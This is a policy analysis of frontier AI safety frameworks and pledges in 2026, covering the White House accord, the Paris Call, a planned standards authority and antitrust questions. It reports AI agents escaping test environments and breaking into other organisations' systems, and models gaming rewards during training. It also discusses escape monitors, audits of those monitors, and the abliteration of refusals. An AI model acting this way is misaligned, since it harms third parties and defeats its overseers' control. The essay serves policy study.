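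Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has answered criticism of this kind with the idea of a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows that it can be careful and still compete, and competition for staff and customers then pushes others to copy its practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, but he thinks the company's record justifies the strategy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate", so he thinks a race toward it isn't worthwhile. They disagree largely about whether the safeguards a company can maintain while competing are good enough, and the rewrite of the policy doesn't settle that.

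### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also allow the companies' safeguards to depend on what rivals do. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. Under it, the company's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, and the company is not required to remain more protective than its rivals.

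Such clauses have a sensible purpose, since strict safeguards on one company's chatbot protect fewer people if anyone can already get dangerous help from another's. But a company can only judge its rival's safeguards from the outside.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies A and B both have safeguards worth 80 points on some scale. Each may relax its safeguards if the other's look weaker, provided it stays 5 points above the level it believes the other has. Each also underestimates the other by 10 points, because it sees the rival's failures in the news but not the safeguards that work.

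| Who moves | Rival's real level | Level the mover sees | Mover's new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| B | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| A | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| B | 65 | 55 | 60 |

After two moves each, A has fallen from 80 to 65 and B from 80 to 60. At every step, the company that moved honestly believed it was the more careful one. It could also argue that a drop of 5 or 10 points did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

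The slide continues as long as the error (10 points) is larger than the required margin (5 points). With a margin of 15, A would have to stay at 85 or above after it first assessed B, so it could not relax. With no margin, even a small error would start the slide. An external assessor who measured both companies in the same way could remove the error and stop the slide.

Anthropic's competitor commitments, by contrast, tighten when other companies tighten theirs. Two companies with commitments like these might both accept strict safeguards if each were sure the other would too. Without a way to check, both could keep weaker safeguards indefinitely while each waits for the other.

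Companies have already loosened some of their commitments. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index lists four pause pledges that were weakened or dropped. The institute reads public documents and also sends companies a questionnaire. The winter 2025 questionnaire covered whistleblowing policies, among other topics, and companies could decline to answer or explain why they kept a policy private (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A company's grade can therefore depend partly on how much it chooses to disclose. The 2026 index also uses evidence only up to early June, so its grades don't reflect what companies did in the summer and autumn.

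### What led to the decisions of 2026

A framework can change a company's conduct only if the company sometimes does something because of it. The main decisions of August to November 2026 had different causes:

| Decision | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (August) | Incidents |
| Anthropic pauses cyber tests and some training (August) | Incidents |
| OpenAI designates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity (September) | The framework |
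| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Its researchers' safety concerns |
| Anthropic declares its AI research threshold met (November) | The framework |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | A decision by its leadership, amid outside pressure |

OpenAI's designation of GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" is the clearest case of a company applying its framework, because the term is a category in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced the designation on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The framework affected who could use which abilities but didn't keep the model off the market. Even here, incidents may have played a part, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July.

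Incidents prompted the pauses in training. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August after its models were involved in such attacks, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, and it paused training of its most capable models again in September after further incidents.

Anthropic paused some of its work in the summer after its models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber tests. For several weeks it also suspended the riskier environments for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Meanwhile, it built monitors that can block a model's attempt to escape a test environment. Most of the suspended work had resumed by the end of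 August. Anthropic gave the incidents as its reason for the pauses and cited no capability threshold.

Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its first incidents because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. Google disclosed incidents from May only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

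Anthropic had also slowed down before the summer, without a public incident. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to earn rewards by pleasing an imagined reviewer. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff could no longer check new ones as fast as the company produced them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. This ordinary quality control may have done as much for safety as some of the formal commitments, though no framework seems to have required it.

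It is unclear whether OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its framework. KTVU reports that the company halted the release on 28 September over safety concerns its researchers had raised, and said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Frameworks are meant to make companies hold back a model after worrying findings. But the reported explanation mentions no threshold that the model had crossed, so the decision could equally have come from managers who had just been through a summer of incidents.

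### The threshold that Anthropic declared met

In November Anthropic announced in the paperwork for its share sale that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. In late October it had warned investors that it might not notice a sharp acceleration of its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said in a further filing that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes all three filings and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

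Anthropic had changed the threshold since February. Version 3.0 described a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By the time of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company had updated this definition. Zinner explains that there are now two ways to meet it:

- A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
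- Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal pace, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration likely.

Anthropic used the second route, relying on what it expects of future models. A day before the filing, it wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

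Outsiders had reached similar conclusions from data on existing models. Anthropic had given METR access to unpublished figures, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned toward thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a broader METR study put the speed-up at about two times, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to show whether the company's speed-up has reached a doubling.

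Relying on forecasts makes sense here because test results show faster progress only after the research behind it is over, so a safety rule that waits for those results will take effect late. But outsiders cannot check the decision. Anthropic removed forecasts for future models from what METR could publish, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details could help rivals go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post in which he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

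Meeting the threshold requires the security work, logging, testing and reporting described above, but not a pause. This is presumably why the Financial Times' *AI advances trigger new safety fears on eve of market debut* (2026) described Anthropic as having activated "part of" its policy.

### The delay to Anthropic's next model

Later in November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted more time to protect its model weights against theft and to make its models behave more reliably. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others.

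Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards and limited internal use of another while testing continued. When a newly trained model advances the company's capabilities, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using it to help build its successors, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. That is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require at first.

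Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. He presented it as one of several voluntary first steps toward the legislation he was proposing. The Responsible Scaling Policy may have influenced how Anthropic used the extra time, because theft of weights and model behaviour are also on the policy's list of work for the threshold the company had just met. But nothing on that list required a delay. Outside pressure probably contributed to the decision too. The announcement came days after Anthropic's record share sale, at the end of a year of widely reported incidents, and the company had already called publicly for a slower pace.

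The delay complicates both sides of the argument over version 3.0. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but a month later it did, for at least six weeks. Anthropic had argued that it could not promise to pause alone, yet it found a unilateral delay manageable. Amodei estimates that only a few months separate the leading American developers, and six weeks is about half of a three-month gap.

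A short, voluntary delay is still much easier for a company to bear than an open-ended pause promised in advance, because the company can end the delay when it likes. Amodei wrote that Anthropic will extend this one if Anthropic itself is "not satisfied" with its progress by January.

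## The White House accord and the Paris Call of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Two shared pledges followed. President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, and a group of governments, companies and non-profits signed the Paris Call on 9 November. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. The accord leaves safety to the companies and their boards, whereas the Paris Call gives public authorities a role, but most of its promises are looser.

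### The four layers of the accord

The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). Trump prefers to call AI of any kind "super intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). On the day of the signing, he ordered federal agencies to use the new name and gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition.

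The accord is two pages long, and one page holds the signatures (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump signed it, along with Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI.

The text begins with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Each company then accepts four "layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

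1. It will implement "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. It will empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
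3. It will partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the controls work as intended.
4. It will designate an independent committee of its board of directors. The committee will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord's verbs (implement, empower, partner, designate) are firmer than many in the 2023 White House commitments, where companies promised to "work toward" sharing information. Whether a company has a board committee for this purpose is a yes-or-no question, but the accord contains no test for whether controls are "robust" or an auditor is "independent".

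The clause on hacking is the most specific part and clearly responds to the summer's incidents. By the time of the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. One more such case would breach the accord on a strict reading, but on a looser one a company complies as long as it has serious controls meant to prevent break-ins, even if they sometimes fail. The words "in unintended ways" also allow authorised security testing, in which a company wants its model to break into something.

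How much the second layer achieves will depend on whether managers listen to the team. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. The accord requires companies to "empower" a team but doesn't mention any power to stop a training run or delay a release.

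### What the accord leaves out

The accord had no deadlines until the companies set dates in December for hiring an auditor and convening their board committees. It has no criteria for passing an audit. Business Standard notes that it does not establish a common auditor appointed by the government, and MercoPress reports that it sets no consequences for a breach.

None of the four layers requires a company to hold back a dangerous model. All six companies had signed the 2024 Seoul pledge, Nvidia later than the others, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't bring below their own thresholds. The accord contains no thresholds. If a company found that its model could help a novice make a nerve agent, it would have to remedy the "issue", but the text doesn't specify whether it must do so before release.

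The four layers don't require anyone to publish anything either. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the company can keep the report private. In 2023, five of the six companies (all but xAI) promised to publish a report on each significant new model and to protect their model weights from theft. None of the four layers directly covers the theft of weights.

The accord omits some commitments on thresholds and halts that its signatories had already put in writing. By December 2025, all six had published a safety framework with at least one condition for halting work, though Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause.

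The accord requires a company to have an external assessor, whereas a company could satisfy the Seoul text by reporting that no outsiders took part in its safety work. This adds little for Anthropic, whose policy already provides for external review of its risk reports, but it could add much more for a company that has never let an outsider examine its controls. The board committee, which sits above the chief executive, also has a formal duty to read the results. However, a shareholder who controls a company's votes can usually replace its directors.

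### What an auditor would check

Under the third layer, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could approve weak controls that work as planned.

Suppose two companies have monitors meant to stop a model from leaving its test environment, and an auditor stages 200 escape attempts at each. The numbers are invented.

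| | Share of attempts the company intends to stop | Attempts stopped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 95% | 184 of 200 (92%) | Controls fall short |
| Company B | 50% | 120 of 200 (60%) | Controls work as intended |

Company B gets the better report even though its monitor misses 80 escapes and A's misses 16. B also has no reason to raise its target, since a higher one would make the next audit harder to pass. A shared minimum would solve this, and the signatories could set one at their meetings, but the accord doesn't contain one. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made the same objection, telling the BBC that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety". MercoPress, which relays her comments, also quotes her calling it "deeply unimpressive".

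The assessor's access matters as much as the criteria. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report drew on unpublished company figures, and METR could ask whether the models had crossed a danger threshold. An auditor under the accord might never consider that question, because its task is to check the controls. The accord doesn't specify which records, models or staff the auditor can have access to, or whether the auditor can publish a disagreement with the company.

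The accord doesn't specify who pays the auditor either. Presumably the company does, as in financial auditing, and also chooses which auditor to hire. That gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, and having only six signatories makes this worse. If an auditor worked for three of them at equal fees, losing one client would cost it a third of its income from the accord. A bank's auditor can replace a lost client far more easily. A common fund that paid all the auditors, or a rule that companies couldn't dismiss an auditor over an unwelcome finding, would reduce the pressure, but the accord has neither.

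The December deadlines leave some of this open. A company can hire an auditor by 31 December without agreeing on what the auditor will examine or when the first assessment is due. The board committee that should receive the auditor's report might not meet for another month or more.

Trump told reporters after the meeting that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex, according to Duball. He was arguing for letting companies police themselves. If he is right, the same difficulty would also limit the auditors in the accord he had just signed, who will need deep access and a lot of help from the company's own staff.

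### Regular meetings and possible laws

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", as quoted by The Western Journal. They could use these meetings to agree on most of what the text lacks, including a shared minimum for controls and a common method of testing them. Because the companies are competitors, they must stay within antitrust law when they set rules together.

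At the end of the accord, the companies wrote that "over time" it may make sense to turn the four layers into laws or regulations, and that they are committed to the layers whether or not a law requires them. The first statement doesn't commit anyone to supporting a particular bill. The second matters more for now, because it means a company can't use the absence of a law as an excuse for ignoring the accord.

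Federal legislation also looked unlikely when the companies signed. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Trump opposes a federal law and Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI. He attended the White House meeting and had called for voluntary commitments, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). The same article quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, calling self-regulation "a recipe for disaster".

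The government has no role in any of the four layers, although the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested some companies' models before release. Trump said he would create a board to oversee the area and appoint an official to lead on it, but he didn't name the board's members at the signing. He called the accord "morally binding" and listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of the models. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which might be able to act against a company that breaks a public promise.

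### The case for flexibility

The Cato Institute offers the fullest defence of the accord. It argues that rules a government writes before any harm has happened tend to be too prescriptive, and that AI changes too quickly for them. Under the accord, each company designs its own controls and has to convince a technical specialist that they are sound. The company can choose its own auditor, who doesn't need a government licence, which avoids the usual problems of licensing. An auditor may also find a flaw before it hurts anyone. If something goes wrong, the audits should help courts tell recklessness from an accident.

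The argument about speed is a good one, because six companies can revise a shared practice at their next meeting. A statute written in early 2026 might have focused on chatbots that explain how to make weapons and missed what became the year's most visible problem, agents that break out of their test environments.

The argument about courts is weaker, because it depends on records that the accord doesn't require anyone to keep or publish. A claimant might obtain the audit reports in a lawsuit, but a customer choosing between two models can't see them. The commentary also doesn't mention that a company free to choose its auditor can look for the most lenient one.

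Cato calls the companies' duties "explicit and clear" but asks which agency or document would determine whether controls are "robust", and it has no answer. It also asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. A new developer that hasn't signed has no duty to comply, and smaller firms had no say in rules that may later govern them. A court might treat the accord as industry custom and apply it to everyone, but only after litigation.

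Cato's main worry is that the government could punish a company with little justification, because the accord neither sets penalties nor limits them. It cites export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as an example of a tool that can work as a ban. A vague pledge can therefore be risky for companies as well as the public. A company also can't prove that it has complied if it doesn't know what counts as a breach.

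### What the Paris Call promises

The Paris Call came out of a video meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held with about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers. The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The call mentions the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork and contains three main promises.

Under the first, policy makers, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework should cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and include shared technical standards. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing protocols and stress-test results.

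This would be a real improvement on the accord. Developers' current thresholds differ so much that outsiders can hardly compare them, and a common format for results would be a start. But the text gives no date for the framework and names nobody to run the repository. Each signatory presumably decides which of its own findings are sensitive.

The second promise, on accountability, contains the strongest commitment in either pledge. Signatories commit to ensuring "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. Unlike the accord, this commitment puts someone other than the company in charge of the standard.

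However, the sentence only has force where such standards exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American, the American government didn't sign, and its president opposes federal AI legislation. California has a law on frontier models, but a state isn't a national authority. The text doesn't specify whether a company answers to the authorities of its home country or to those of every country where it sells its models. An American company could plausibly claim that no standard applies to it yet.

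Frontier developers make some further promises of their own:

- They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
- They will support testing by qualified independent evaluators, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".
- They will build fail-safe mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

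The second of these has so many qualifiers that a company may not have to change anything. For example, a company that gives outsiders very little access could continue to do so, because that would be consistent with its existing practice. Macron described the result more generously, saying that the participants had agreed to better independent and public assessment of the risks from the most advanced models, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*.

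The shutdown promise is firmer, and it usefully covers models that the public never sees, but the text doesn't specify when a company must use the mechanism. A developer also can't shut down copies of a model that other people run, and some signatories, such as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, release open-weight models that anyone can download. People can edit those weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests, a technique called abliteration. The developers "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it, but they don't promise any particular measure.

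Third, the signatories commit to sharing information and to early warning systems, but the details are tentative. They "recognize the value" of better reporting of serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments make a clearer promise to offer secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. They also recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

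The Paris Call has no penalties either. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it has no means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* quotes his reason: "Because it hasn't worked before." The record of the Seoul pledge gives him some support, since ten months after the deadline, eight of its twenty signatories still hadn't published the framework they had promised.

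### Who signed in Paris

Official sources differ on who signed the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch page adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

Japan, at least, seems to be on the Dutch list by mistake. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the government had decided not to sign because it was too early to favour a particular approach, according to Sada Elbalad's Arabic news report *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) also counts six signatory states, and names eight countries whose leaders joined Macron's meeting. Those eight and France are the nine countries on the Dutch page, so the Dutch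 government may have listed the participants instead of the signatories. Six is therefore the best count for the launch, though other governments can still join.

The Dutch page and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits the word. The difference is in the preamble and doesn't change any of the promises.

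Canada's list has ten companies. The Dutch list has nine, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Canada also names four civil society signatories: Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri.

The companies that signed the two 2026 pledges had very different records of signing the earlier ones. The table includes Amazon because it signed both earlier pledges but neither of the new ones.

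| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul | Accord 2026 | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia | No | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |

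Half of the Paris companies were new to these pledges, and several are far from the frontier of general-purpose AI. Synthesia, for example, makes AI-generated video, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models. OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, also signed. Microsoft signed in Paris after sending representatives to the White House in September without signing the accord.

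Four of the accord's six signatories stayed out of the Paris Call, which limits what it can do. A public repository without results from Google, Meta or xAI would leave out some of the most capable models. An early warning system would work less well without Google and Meta, which have both disclosed incidents. No Chinese company has joined either pledge, whereas three joined the Seoul commitments.

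The American and Chinese governments haven't signed the Paris Call either, according to BetaKit. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, joined the meeting. At the United Nations in September, Trump had already rejected regulating AI before it causes harm, while the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had called for "a single set of global principles and standards". The European Union had no official representative on the list of participants, according to Arab48, although it has already written binding rules for frontier AI models.

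## The planned industry standards authority and antitrust law

The six signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but four of them already belonged to a body that could set such standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month as the first White House commitments. By September 2026, three of those founders were planning a second body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would have to enforce its rules without a regulator's powers, and its members would have to comply with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

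### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum is a non-profit that its members fund and govern. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on subjects such as capability tests, safeguards and outside assessment. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments had promised only to work toward this kind of exchange.

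The Forum can't do much to a member that behaves badly. Its reports are only advice, so a company can ignore them without breaking any rule. A company can also leave the Forum and keep selling its models. Any penalty would need the support of the other members, which might later face penalties themselves.

### From Hassabis's proposal to a private plan

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body on 14 July 2026, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). It would test the most powerful systems before release. He wanted it modelled on the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, as an alternative to a new federal agency. Hassabis wrote that its funding should be substantial and "likely mostly come from industry", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google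 are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

At first the companies wanted the government to take part. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays reporting by the American technology publication The Information from unnamed sources.

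The authority would have four main functions, according to the same account:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out what the companies' earlier voluntary commitments require in practice
- setting qualifications for independent auditors

The third function could supply the shared definitions and tests that the earlier pledges lack.

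The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members thought it lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests. The group also hadn't decided how the two bodies would divide the testing or how membership would work.

The group had discussed several people for the top posts, though it hadn't approached all of them. They included Sriram Krishnan, who was a White House adviser on AI until June; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, were possible scientific advisers. Both know the field well, but each would have a conflict of interest. METR reviews developers' safety claims, so Barnes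 could be advising on the qualifications her own organisation would need, and Christiano would be advising on standards for OpenAI.

The authority was still a plan in late September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the end of 2026 or early 2027 as the hoped-for launch date. On 15 September, OpenAI publicly confirmed only that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, though some websites describe the authority as if it already exists. All the details of its functions and staffing come from one publication's unnamed sources, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that The Next Web had not verified them.

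### What the stockbrokers' regulator can do

The companies are modeling the planned AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is also private and funded by its industry. FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules. FINRA can fine or suspend firms and bar individuals from the industry. Firms and individuals can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts.

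FINRA can also expel a firm, although in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) a federal appeals court found that it probably can't do so before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

| | FINRA | The planned AI authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies join? | Yes, under federal law | No law requires it |
| Who approves the rules? | The SEC | The authority itself, without government oversight |
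| What penalties can it impose? | Fines, suspension, expulsion | The companies haven't set any out |
| What happens to an expelled company? | It can't legally trade securities for the public | It can keep selling its models |

The AI companies could create some of these powers by contract. For example, each member might deposit $100 million and forfeit part of it after a serious breach. That would be a real penalty, but only for companies that signed, and a member could leave when its contract allowed. Expulsion would matter more if large customers refused to buy from developers outside the authority, but there is currently little sign of that.

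Government supervision can also protect a private regulator from antitrust claims. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that brokers' fixed commissions were immune from such claims because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. A body that no public agency oversees couldn't use that defence. If the companies went ahead without the government, they would lose this possible defence as well as a means of enforcement.

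### When safety cooperation becomes unlawful

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge a shared safety standard by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition, and many such standards pass easily. Courts are far more hostile to agreements that fix prices or limit output.

An agreement to improve a product more slowly can also be unlawful. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. Their joint research was lawful in itself, but the government alleged that they had also agreed not to get ahead of one another. They settled the case that year without a trial.

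Good motives may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from bidding against each other on price because it thought price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that a defendant can argue that a rule makes competition work better, but not that competition itself is too dangerous. This is awkward for AI companies because one of the main arguments for a joint slowdown is that racing each other is dangerous.

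The planned authority's functions would carry different amounts of legal risk. A common form for reporting incidents should carry little, as long as companies don't use it to exchange release plans or prices. A rule that every member must run a certain test before release may delay some models, but the delay is a side effect of making the product safer. An agreement not to train larger models before June would restrict output directly. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) mentions Elon Musk's suggestion that rival laboratories test one another's models before release. This could improve safety, but it would also give competitors an early look at each other's products.

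### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) and Google on 18 September 2026. They filed the case in federal court in Northern California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this made the subscriptions less valuable.

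The plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him. But they say it began in July, when senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The signatories asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

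The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down alone for safety, but they object to what they call "collective restraint". They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or antitrust exemptions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

The public record is better evidence that the four leaders shared an opinion than that their companies made a deal. Plaintiffs in a case like this must show an agreement, and companies that merely act alike haven't necessarily made one. Altman's reply to Amodei contained one firm commitment, to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He also wrote that "we need to pace the frontier", but he named no date, model or limit on training. Private messages between the companies could change this assessment, and plaintiffs would get access to them if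 a lawsuit went far enough.

Later delays don't settle whether developers coordinated, because a delay that a company chose alone looks much the same from outside as one it agreed with rivals. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it pauses training or holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards. The plaintiffs accept that this is lawful if OpenAI decided alone. It therefore helps a developer to record its own reasons at the time of a delay.

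The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something. That could be difficult, because nobody knows which models the companies would otherwise have released or whether those models would have been worth more to customers. None of the four companies had commented by the day after the filing, and no court appears to have ruled on the claims.

### Do the companies need a waiver?

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether they can cooperate under existing law without legal risk. Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government should mediate talks between the laboratories "or at least enable" them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

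Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, repeated this three days later and pointed to airlines, which have long worked together on safety.

Both men could be right, because they may be thinking of different kinds of cooperation. Airlines share information about accidents and faults, but they can't agree to fly fewer planes. AI companies can probably share similar information without special permission. If Amodei wants the laboratories to agree on how fast to develop AI, he needs legal protection much more than OpenAI does for a testing standard.

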